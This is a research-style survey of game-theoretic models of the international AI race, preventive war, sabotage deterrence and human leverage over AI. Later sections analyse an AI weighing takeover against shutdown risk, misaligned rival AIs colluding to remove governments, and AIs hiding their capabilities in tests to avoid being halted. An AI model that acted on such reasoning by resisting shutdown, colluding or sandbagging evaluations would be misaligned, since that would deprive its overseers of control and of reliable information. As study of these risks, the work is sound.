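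Subversion requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the frontrunner wins 80% of the time when both states race or both pause, but the laggard can catch up by racing alone, so that each wins half the time. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.2 from pausing and 0.425 − 0.075*C* from racing, so it races when *C* is below 3. If the laggard races, the frontrunner's expected payoff is 0.68 − 0.15*C* from racing and 0.5 − 0.075*C* from pausing, so it pauses when *C* is above 2.4. When *C* is between 2.4 and 3, the frontrunner therefore pauses and the laggard races.

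A lead therefore has mixed effects on stability. Equal states could settle on a mutual pause once *C* passed 1.5, but when one state leads, the laggard would break the pause if *C* were below 3. Above 3, however, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome when one state leads, whereas equal states could remain stuck in a race until *C* reached 7.5.

Greater uncertainty favours restraint in this model. Roussel and colleagues plotted results for two levels of uncertainty, one twice as high as the other. For equal states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9 at the lower level, and about 0.8 and 2.2 at the higher. A lone racer wins 82% of the time at the lower level but only 68% at the higher, so a state gains less by cutting corners when uncertainty is high.

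### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, summarises the popular case for racing, "if we don't build it, someone worse will", as a prisoner's dilemma. In the post's worked example, two states are in a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.5 and in a trust game when *C* is between 1.5 and 7.5.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. A superintelligence would be worth racing for only if it could overwhelm every rival's army, and losing control of such a system would be ruinous for its makers too. It would also have to improve so fast that rivals couldn't catch up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. In the terms of the worked example, whatever makes the prize larger also raises *C* and the chance of catastrophe.

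Katzke and Futerman set the payoffs at 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for a state that holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will, compared with 75% in Skyrms's version of the stag hunt. They conclude that inspections could make cooperation possible even if they were far from perfect. Their reasoning supports the order of the payoffs, but not the assumption that mutual restraint is ten times better than mutual racing. Leaders may also reject the order. If they consider a rival's victory as bad as human extinction, then *C* is 0 in the worked example, and racing against a cautious rival is the better choice unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 37.5%.

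Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to find a formula that both camps could accept. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development of AGI. The first to build it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that develops at the normal pace beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and a trust game if *c* is greater. For example, if winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and *x* is 0.2, the threshold for *c* is 0.3.

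In this model, mutual acceleration is stable however large the harm *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both suffer *c* in full, so the other has no reason to hold back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a cautious state that wins prevents the catastrophe, so it has a reason to hold back alone when *C* is high enough. Their assumption suits an accident in the winner's own laboratory, while a fixed harm suits dangers that spread however the race ends, such as a reckless competitor's models helping terrorists to make weapons.

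If the race is a trust game, each government's beliefs about the other matter a great deal. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. Critics of a moratorium cite the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, but a company's plan is weak evidence of its government's intentions.

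### Whether the winner would dominate

All these models depend on how much the winner gains. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that the first builder of sufficiently advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead keeps growing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only a few months could be decisive.

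*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt this. If AI advances through many small steps, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Keeping a large lead is hard because followers can train their models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of computer security, most observers put AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would stop the most capable states. Rivals could also sabotage the leader's data centres. Military strength also depends partly on making large numbers of weapons, which could take time even with excellent designs.

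An explosion of AI-led research might still create a large lead before anyone could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that progress this fast would also make loss of control more likely, and that if humans lost control, no human faction would have the advantage. Their argument weakens the case for racing, but it doesn't make the race less dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express these doubts by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Initially, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The risks of a race reduce the payoff for mutual racing to 1, and doubts about dominance reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3. Racing is then no better than restraint against a cautious rival but still better against a racing one, so these payoffs alone give a government no reason to stop. The argument also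 depends on two other points they make, that racing encourages the rival to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as shared safety research.

A smaller prize makes more difference in the worked example. If a safe loss were worth half as much as a safe win, instead of nothing, mutual pausing would become stable at a *C* of 0.25 and mutual racing would stop being stable at 3.25. Persuading governments that coming second is tolerable could therefore encourage restraint as much as persuading them that superintelligence is dangerous.

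Aschenbrenner also argues that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. The 2013 model partly supports this, since the leader's safety level in it rises with its lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if racing for that lead doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more capable one replaces it. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan relies on China not attacking first and on the American government caring about safety once it is ahead.

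### More players, repeated moves and what follows the race

Roussel and colleagues limited their model to two states and expect restraint to be harder with more. Extending the worked example to five equal states supports this. Suppose a lone racer is still four times as likely to win as each cautious rival. It then wins half the time and gets an average payoff of 0.425 − 0.075*C*, compared with the 0.2 each state gets if all five pause. The *C* needed for a stable mutual pause rises from 1.5 to 3, and mutual racing remains stable up to *C* = 12.6.

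Countries can also change their minds during a race. In a second model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI arrives in a random round, and both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI until then. Suppose each country sticks to one policy, *x* is 0.2, the prize is 1 and the shared cost is 0.1, which would be a prisoner's dilemma if they played once. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable only if it earns at least 0.2 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is 10%, an extra 0.02 is enough. Restraint is therefore harder when countries believe AGI is close. Restraint may also not pay better in the meantime, because a country that races could have better products to sell. If countries can detect cheating and punish it by racing for good, and AGI is far enough away, restraint can be stable as long as mutual restraint pays better than mutual racing.

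Other researchers have modeled how the race develops over time. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over a series of games and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic, when under investment theory such great uncertainty should make them wait. Tan models the race as one in which either side can move first at any moment. Fear of being too late can then outweigh the value of waiting, so the calming effect of uncertainty in the model by Roussel and colleagues may not carry over to a race that unfolds over time.

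Models that treat each state as one player leave out its internal politics. Roussel and colleagues mention that a president faces an election every four years and may put short-term advantage first. Leaders may also gain more from winning than their citizens do. Suppose the public puts *C* at 2, which makes the race a trust game, but the leaders value victory twice as much and fear catastrophe equally. For the leaders, *C* is 1, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which have inside information and a commercial interest in the outcome.

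The models also stop too early to show whether humans would keep control. Roussel and colleagues end the game when one state builds superintelligence, although they accept that the loser might carry on and build its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that misuse, gradual disempowerment and the failure of later, more powerful systems would still be possible after a safe start. If the winner had a 1% chance of losing control in each later year, the chance of losing it within fifty years would be about 39%, far more than the 15% risk in the race itself. Restraint doesn't preserve the balance of power in these models either. Even if both states pause, one still wins, and if the winner takes all, it dominates the loser as completely as it would have after a race.

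## Models of bargaining, deterrence and preventive attack between factions

In the race models, a faction that is falling behind can only work faster or take more risks. In reality, it could also bargain with the leader, threaten it, sabotage its data centres or start a war. Political scientists have modelled these choices for decades, mostly in disputes over territory, and some now apply the same models to AI.

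### Why rational factions fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so rational enemies should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Suppose A would beat B 60% of the time, the winner takes a prize worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. On average, war is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both do better than war if they divide the prize and A gets between 50 and 70. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that such settlements exist under broad conditions and asked what could stop leaders from agreeing on one.

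One obstacle to bargaining is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast and a convincing explanation would have given away the war plan. AI powers could have the same difficulty, because a state that proves it can break into a rival's networks also shows the rival what to repair.

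The other obstacle is the commitment problem. Two sides can agree about their relative strength and fully understand each other's motives, yet still fight because one of them would have a reason to break the bargain later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, treats this as the greater danger.

A large advantage to striking first creates one kind of commitment problem. Suppose A wins 65% of the wars it starts but only 40% of those B starts, with the same prize and costs as before. A will then accept no less than 55 and B no less than 50, which adds up to more than the prize. Peace would still be better for both than war, but neither can trust the other to wait. Repeated dealings do not help, because a faction that loses to a surprise attack may not survive to the next round. Fearon doubts that this often causes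 war by itself. He thinks it usually leaves less room for agreement, which makes other problems harder to solve.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that surprise attacks, preventive wars and disputes over strategic territory have the same cause. If a strong side's position is about to worsen by more than the losses that peace would avoid, its rival cannot credibly promise it as much as it could secure by fighting now. The two sides may also be bargaining over a source of power, such as advanced AI chips. Powell finds that such bargaining can survive a series of small concessions that each shift power slightly, but can fail when a single concession shifts it a lot.

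### A worked preventive war

Suppose a faction in relative decline would win a war today with probability *p*, but its chance would fall to *p* − *D* from the next period on. The prize is worth 1 per period, and whoever wins a war keeps it forever. Both factions value each period at a fraction *b* of the one before, so holding the prize forever is worth 1/(1 − *b*), or 10 when *b* is 0.9. War reduces the declining faction's payoff by a one-time amount *c*.

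If it attacks now, it can expect *p*/(1 − *b*) − *c*. If it waits, fighting in the next period will be worth only (*p* − *D*)/(1 − *b*) − *c*, and the rising faction, which sets the terms in this model, will offer just enough to match that. The rising faction can make peace more attractive today by giving up the whole of the current prize, worth 1. It cannot credibly promise more of the later prizes, because by then it will be strong enough to take them back. The declining faction therefore attacks if

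*p*/(1 − *b*) − *c* > 1 + *b*[(*p* − *D*)/(1 − *b*) − *c*],

which simplifies to

*p* + *bD*/(1 − *b*) − *c*(1 − *b*) > 1.

With *p* = 0.5, *b* = 0.9 and *c* = 1, this becomes 0.5 + 9*D* − 0.1 > 1, so a shift of about 7 percentage points is enough to cause war. With *c* = 3 it takes about 9 points. Tripling *c* makes little difference because the rising faction can threaten war in every later period, and so takes most of what the other side saves by not fighting. As Fearon points out, the declining faction fights because of the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear a future attack.

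The model assumes that both sides know *p* and *D*, that neither can stop the shift, that they care only about average outcomes, and that a war settles the matter permanently. The result also depends on who sets the terms. In Powell's version, fighting permanently destroys a fraction of the prize, and the declining side makes the offers, so it keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. If that fraction is 10%, the same factions fight only over a shift of 18 percentage points or more. If it is 30%, the shift would have to be 53 points, more than a faction that starts with a 50% chance of winning can lose. The destruction caused by war can therefore deter it if the weakening faction still has some say in the settlement.

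A strong faction may attack over a smaller expected loss of power than a weak one would. If the declining faction would win 90% of the time today and fighting itself did no damage, the prospect of its odds falling by just over one percentage point is enough, because it already expects to win nearly everything and the other side has little to offer it. A government facing a fast-growing AI company at home might be in this position. Seizing the company by law would do far less damage than a war, and the government would probably succeed if it acted early.

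The rising faction can sometimes prevent the attack by limiting its own growth. In the first example, it would be safe if it gained no more than six points a period. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A leading AI power might likewise have reason to share technology or build more slowly. But its rival would have to be able to see it doing so, because a promise to grow slowly is as hard to trust as a promise to be generous later.

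Powell also considers leaders who benefit from a war that is bad for their country. If winning makes a ruling group more likely to stay in power, and nobody can guarantee it a fair share of the country's wealth once it leaves office, it may prefer a large share of the wealth left after a war to a smaller share of the wealth under peace. This war would not happen if each country acted as a single player. Public control could therefore help keep the peace between factions, if the public can stop its leaders from fighting for their own benefit.

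### Takeoff speed and the value of a lead

The size of *D* depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capability grows once AI does most AI research. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. A lead of a few months means little while progress is gradual, but it becomes a much larger gap in capability if AI speeds up AI research enormously. If research moves ten times faster, a three-month lead is equivalent to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

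The speed of a shift in power matters even if its total size is the same, because a slow takeoff gives the rising faction time to make concessions that keep its rival from attacking. In the worked example, a shift of 20 points in one period causes war, but a shift of five points in each of four periods does not. To keep the peace, the rising faction would have to leave its rival 85% of the prize at first, falling to 70% in the fourth period. It could then cut the rival's share to 20%.

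Keeping factions evenly matched would keep *D* small, but Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves companies less time to align and control their systems, and so looks to legal duties on AI companies instead. The two goals conflict because equality between factions makes preventive war less likely, while a comfortable lead gives the leader time to keep its own AI under control. Slowing every faction down would help reduce the risk of war and allow more time for control.

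A large gap in capability may have little effect on who would win a war, Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of the United States' population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, AI would have to find and destroy nearly all the rival's weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could be confident of doing either, since nobody can rehearse such an attack and thousands of separate steps would have to work. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would destroy them all only 13% of the time.

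This reasoning makes *D* small for states with well-protected nuclear forces, but it does not cover states without such forces, or companies, which have none. It also does not rule out war between nuclear powers. Fearon compares their conflicts to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat the side with the stronger army. A large enough stake in AI could lead both sides to accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

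Leaders also act on what they believe *D* to be. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if the strike were technically impossible. In the worked example, a government that expected to lose 10 points would attack even if the true figure were 2. Convincing it of the true figure would be difficult for the same reason that Japan could not convince Russia.

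### Whether several powers would survive

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "polarity problem" for the question of whether one powerful AI system or several would survive. In their model, the first system to become capable enough tries to disable all the others permanently, and the second tries to build a defence in time. The first wins if its attack takes less time than its head start plus the time its rival needs to build a defence. With an average head start of 60 days, an attack that takes 6 days and a defence that takes 3, a single survivor is almost certain. With a head start of 15 days and an attack that takes 30, several survive more than 99% of the time.

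Takeoff speed doesn't affect the result in their basic model because both systems take equally long to become capable. It does once Cotra's point is included. Suppose an attack takes 300 days to prepare, a defence takes 200, and the leader starts on the attack 90 days before the other side starts on the defence. The defence is ready on day 290, 10 days before the attack. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times faster but the head start is still 90 days, the attack is ready on day 30 and the defence on day 110.

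Defenders may do better than this suggests. In cybersecurity, small investments favour the attacker, who needs only one weakness, but large investments can favour the defender, who may find and repair nearly every weakness. If Fearon is right, nuclear states also built their most important defence long before the race began. The model therefore applies more naturally to rival AI systems or companies than to nuclear powers.

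Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several surviving systems would probably be safer for humans than one, because even if each AI has only a 10% chance of being aligned, a large group would contain some that take humanity's side. Humans might also join a coalition, as small countries do. They accept that constant fighting among the systems could reverse this conclusion, since the wars could kill people even if they were not about humans.

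### Three or more factions

With more than two factions, the main danger may come from allies. *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models how ruling groups form when nobody can make binding promises. In the simplest version of the model, any group with more than half the total strength can expel the rest at no cost. Some of its members may then be able to expel others. Everyone can foresee this, so a group lasts only if no smaller group within it is both strong enough to take over and stable enough to last itself.

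In this model, two factions of unequal strength cannot share power, because the stronger removes the weaker. Three factions can share power if, for example, their strengths are 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker member of each possible pair therefore refuses to join, and all three factions remain.

If a faction of strength 10 joins, the total is 22, so a group needs more than 11 to win. The original three have 12 between them and know that their group will be stable afterwards, so they expel the newcomer. The newcomer cannot save itself by finding allies. In a group with any one or two of the others, it would have more than half of the strength and could expel them later, so they have no reason to trust it.

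At strength 13, the same newcomer would outweigh all three combined and could rule alone. A leading AI power could therefore be most exposed when it is clearly ahead but not yet dominant, and a fast takeoff would shorten the time its rivals had to act. Smaller changes can also upset the original balance. If the faction of strength 5 grew to 8, or the two weaker ones merged into a faction of strength 7, one faction would outweigh the rest. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, merging teams made the race safer.

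When all factions are about equally strong, only groups of one, three, seven, fifteen and so on are stable. Five factions would shrink to three, because any three could expel the other two and then remain stable. Seven would hold together, because a majority needs at least four members, and groups of four, five or six would themselves break up.

These results depend on expulsion being certain to succeed and harmless to those who carry it out. Two nuclear powers can coexist because neither can remove the other without unacceptable losses. The model fits better where removing a rival does little harm to those who do it, for example among companies that compete for control of a government, or among officials who share command of an AI system.

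### Deterrence by sabotage

A declining faction might be able to stop the shift in power without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers can already do this. It calls the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project, because they would be in danger whether that state kept control of the AI or lost it. The threat of this response should deter states from trying.

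A state could escalate in steps, starting with espionage, then secretly corrupting a rival's training runs or making its chips fail more often. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, then missile strikes, and finally attacks or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence against all this is impractical. Putting a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

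Deterrence works in their scheme only if states can see what their rivals are building, can attack it, and know in advance what will provoke an attack. They therefore propose clear thresholds, inspections, data centres far from cities and formal understandings not to fortify them. Controls on chip smuggling would keep large AI projects out of the hands of governments or groups that threats might not deter. The standoff is meant to be temporary and to give states time to agree on how to develop more capable AI safely.

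The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect, because a country that starts a nuclear war may lose everything, whereas a country whose AI project fails can try again. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth ten times what a country loses if its rivals wreck the project. The country will try unless it thinks its rivals have more than a 91% chance of stopping it. Even if they stop nine attempts in ten, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

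Detection is therefore a serious problem. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes little more than an undiscovered flaw in their phones or office software. They also suggest that AI systems acting as inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. Spying may work well enough while companies have poor security. Better security would keep models away from terrorists and thieves, but it would also weaken deterrence. Both sides would have to trust the AI inspectors, and neither could easily be sure that the other had not tampered with them.

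Red lines are hard to draw because AI usually improves in small steps. A state might tolerate each advance and then find that it had missed its chance to respond to their combined effect. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that thresholds are difficult to define and will need constant revision. The most natural line in their account is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. This definition does not specify how much human help would keep a project below the threshold, so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a laboratory had crossed it.

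Sabotage could also lead to the war it is meant to prevent. A state might mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider attack, or respond to a missile strike with one of its own. Agreed escalation ladders and remote sites reduce that risk. Covert sabotage is attractive because the victim may blame bad luck, but in that case it won't deter the victim from continuing. If it is obvious who did it, the victim has a reason to retaliate. Mueller notes that a state also cannot easily deter secret attacks on its own projects by threatening punishment, because it may not know whom to punish.

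Critics of mutual sabotage would rather make attacks less useful. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats. RAND's similar strategy for the United States, "AGI Rideout", would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. These proposals conflict with mutual sabotage because rivals cannot block work in a data centre that can survive their attacks. In the worked example, resilience would make attacking less promising but would not stop the shift in power. Resilience is the better approach if Fearon is right that AI will change little between nuclear powers, but it is riskier if he is wrong.

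### War between humans and AI systems

In the models of preventive war and sabotage, factions own the AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AI systems that are themselves parties to the conflict. The argument covers systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason about strategy and are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

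Goldstein expects both of Fearon's obstacles to be worse between humans and AI systems than between states. The two have never fought a war, so neither side would have past wars from which to judge its chances. Tests of AI capability do not translate into odds of victory, and many people would assume that a machine could not be a serious opponent. Power would also keep shifting from humans to AI systems, which might improve suddenly or redesign themselves.

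Some compromises would make the problem worse. If humans allowed an AI to improve itself a little, it could use the power it gained to demand more. If the AI accepted an off-switch, it would be less able to resist later demands from humans. Each side would be bargaining over something that determined its strength in the next round, like two countries negotiating over a hill that overlooks both their capitals.

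A war might be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies have sometimes kept wars small by respecting an obvious boundary, such as a coastline, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, while a side that escalates alone gets 0.3 and its opponent gets nothing. This is a trust game, and each side should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so it is less clear which boundaries each side would expect the other to respect.

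Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, giving AI systems territory and letting them take part in democratic politics. The cap follows most directly from the worked inequality because it keeps *D* small, but it requires human factions to cooperate. A government that capped its own systems while its rivals did not would reduce the risk of war with those systems but increase the risk of war with its rivals.

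*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* gives a rough measure of how much an AI might sacrifice to escape human control. The AI in its model earns 1 per period, values each period at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance of permanent shutdown in every period. Obedience is worth about 50 to it. Taking over is worth 99 minus whatever it loses in the process, so it would accept a loss of up to about 49, or half of the most it could earn. An AI that valued each period at 90% of the one before, with a 10% risk of shutdown, would accept a loss of only 3.7.

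These figures assume that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, even an attempt with no other downside would be worthwhile for the more patient AI only if its chance of success were at least 51%. Good security could therefore keep a misaligned AI obedient, much as protected nuclear forces deter a stronger state.

People could also pacify the AI by making shutdown less likely. If the risk fell from 1% to 0.1% per period, the AI would accept a loss of at most about 8 to escape. But humans who promised almost never to switch it off would give up much of the leaders' control they wanted to protect.

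### Whether rival AI systems would take each other's side

A balance of power between two governments gives them little protection if their AI systems secretly cooperate. Cotra considers the case in which the American and Chinese militaries both depend on severely misaligned AI systems. Even if the two systems had different goals, they might work together to remove both governments, as happens in the scenario *AI 2027*.

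This requires both systems to be misaligned. If each had an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that both were would be 1%. But Cotra expects developers to train such systems in broadly similar ways, so one flaw in the method could affect both, and the chance of both being misaligned could be close to 10%. Rivalry protects people better when factions build their AI in different ways.

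The AI systems would also have a commitment problem. Suppose the two systems have strengths of 5 and 4, and their governments have 3 and 2. Together the AI systems could expel both governments, but in the coalition model the stronger system would then remove the weaker one. The weaker system would do better to join the governments, because the three could defeat the stronger system and none of them could dominate the other two. In this example, a misaligned AI would defend human governments out of self-interest.

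That protection disappears if AI systems can make promises to each other that humans cannot make. Two copies of the same model with the same goal might not need promises. Systems with different goals might be able to inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that served both. The governments' position would also weaken as their share of the total strength fell. If the governments had strengths of 0.4 each instead of 3 and 2, the stronger AI could defeat everyone else combined, and the weaker AI would gain nothing by siding with the humans.

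## Models of whether humans keep leverage over their AI

The models of bargaining and war take each side's strength as given. They don't explain where human strength would come from once AI can do most human work, or whether factions at peace with each other would keep control of their own AI. Several models published in 2026 address these questions. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, by Aydin Mohseni, tests the hope that people and AI will keep needing each other and that their relationship will therefore stay good for both.

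### What a bargain guarantees

In Mohseni's model, the human population and the AI population divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI reliably acts as if it were pursuing a goal. Before AI, people held all the resources but used them less productively. If AI makes resources in human hands 5 times as productive, people need only a fifth of the stock to be as well off as before.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
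|---|---|---|
| *κ* | Capability | How much the AI achieves of its own goal per unit of resources |
| *θ* | Independence | The fraction of that output the AI could still produce without people, from 0 to 1 |
| *α* | Alignment | The weight the AI gives to human welfare instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1 |
| *xₕ* | Needed share | The share of resources that leaves people as well off as before AI |

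The outcome also depends on each side's disagreement point, which is what it would have if the two failed to agree. For people, this may be worse than life before AI, because an AI that outbids them for land and energy can leave them with less even if nobody fights. If failing to agree would leave people with half their former welfare, they would do better to accept a deal that left them with 60% of it. They would then be worse off than if AI had never existed, even though the deal was peaceful and voluntary.

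### What people can get by exchange

An AI with no alignment gives people resources only to keep them working. Their cooperation accounts for a fraction 1 − *θ* of its output, where *θ* is the AI's independence, so it will never give them more than that share. If people need a share of 0.2, exchange can protect them only while *θ* is below 0.8. If sustaining the workers and institutions the AI relies on takes a larger share, such as 0.3, the limit falls to 0.7.

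This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is, because an AI ten times as capable gains ten times as much from human help but also gives up ten times as much with each unit of resources it hands over. People therefore need to watch how much of the work of making chips, generating power and running data centres still requires humans.

People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. Suppose the AI's independence is 0.5, so people could in principle receive up to half of the resources, and a breakdown would halve their former welfare. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, Mohseni's formulas give people 24%, a little more than they need. If the AI has 80% of the bargaining power, because it is more patient, acts faster or can make firmer commitments, they get 15%. Mohseni computed results for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A mutually beneficial deal was possible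 in 62% of them, but the predicted bargain was mutually beneficial in only 37%. These proportions depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. When the AI is fully independent, they must be able to destroy more than 20% of its output to secure their 20% share. If they can destroy 3 units, that is 30% of the output of an AI with a capability of 10, but only 3% for one with a capability of 100. This leverage is also precarious because the AI would do better without people, which gives it a reason to remove the threat.

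### Rival buyers and rival sellers

If several AI powers bid for people's cooperation, they will raise their offers until the winner gains nothing by winning. This happens when the human share reaches 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is the AI's independence. Competition would therefore raise the human share to 50% at an independence of 0.5, but only to 10% at 0.9, which is half of what people need. Having more than two bidders would not raise the share further. The systems may not compete at all if they are copies of one model or belong to one developer.

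The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and it is best used for what it does best. In the model, this means independence stays below 1. People remain as well off as before only if what they add is worth more than the share they need. Smith notes that if energy can be turned into computing power, starving humans to make more AI might be profitable.

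Competition among humans can also weaken their leverage. Suppose an AI needs technicians to maintain its power plants and would give up to 30% of its resources for them. It can hire from any of three countries, each of which would accept 5%. Any country that asks for 10% loses the work to one that asks for 9%, so the share falls to 5%. A coalition of all three could ask for nearly 30%. An AI's dependence on humans therefore protects only the humans it cannot replace with others.

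This matters for plans to govern AI through control of computing power, because the leverage goes to whoever controls the chips. The leaders of a faction that controlled them could truthfully report that humans still had a strong hold over AI, even if most humans had none. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, and the AI's capability is 100. Without any alignment, the elite stays above its pre-AI standard of living until independence reaches 0.92. To do the same, the rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. Mohseni assumed that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Without those two assumptions, they would need no alignment at 0.5, so the example shows only that leverage could become this unequal.

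### Alignment when people have no leverage

At full independence, every unit of resources that people hold is a loss to an AI that does not value their welfare. To let them keep the needed share, the AI sacrifices *κxₕ* of its own output. In return, human welfare is 0.63 on the model's scale, the level before AI. An AI with alignment *α* gains from this only if *α* × 0.63 is more than (1 − *α*) × *κxₕ*, so the alignment people need is at least

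*κxₕ* / (*κxₕ* + 0.63).

The required alignment approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as capability grows. With a needed share of 0.2, it is 0.76 for a capability of 10 and 0.97 for a capability of 100. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the figures rise to 0.84 and 0.98. All of these numbers depend on the units of measurement, so an alignment of 0.76 doesn't mean that 76% of an AI's behaviour is good.

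That result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals: as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources must become ever more valuable to it relative to that unit's value to people. An AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible fits the premise, but one whose goal is to run a single factory well does not. When Mohseni repeated his calculations with goals whose value did not grow with capability, the required alignment stayed below 0.9 in all 16,384 cases.

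Growth could also make the premise false. If AI made human-held resources 50 times as productive instead of 5, people would need a share of only 0.02, and the minimum alignment for a capability of 100 would fall from 0.97 back to 0.76. If human workers and institutions could run on 2% of resources, exchange would also protect people for longer, until independence reached 0.98. But technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, while pursuing an open-ended goal can use any amount.

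People may also want to keep the ability to correct their AI, which is harder to secure than a comfortable income. Suppose they value control and consumption equally, and the AI expects to achieve its goal fully if nobody interferes. The AI then accepts full human control only if its alignment is at least 0.17 when that control means a 10% chance of being corrected, and at least 0.64 when the chance is 90%. More effective oversight therefore requires a more aligned AI, even if the AI's goals are satiable. In this version of the model, people could be rich and still be worse off than before AI because they had lost control.

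### Stopping while people still can

People could use their leverage early by halting development before AI becomes independent. A commitment problem arises because the AI cannot credibly promise to stay generous once it is stronger. Mohseni worked through an example in which people choose whether to allow a second, more capable generation of AI. With no alignment, they halted in 65% of cases even though both sides could have gained from a binding deal. At an alignment of 0.8, the share rose to 86%, because moderately aligned AI treated people so well in the first period that they had more to lose. Unnecessary halts disappeared only once alignment passed about 0.995.

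A halt also requires people to know how capable their AI is. If they would stop any system found to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to perform badly in tests. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to it and evaluators detect 60% of attempts at concealment. Concealment then gives it a 40% chance of continuing, worth 4 on average, so it will hide its abilities if the drawbacks of doing so are smaller than that. An aligned AI that also values continuing will do the same, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not show that it was misaligned. This result holds only if highly capable systems are rare enough that people let a system continue when a test doesn't reveal high capability. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone.

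### Selection among AI variants

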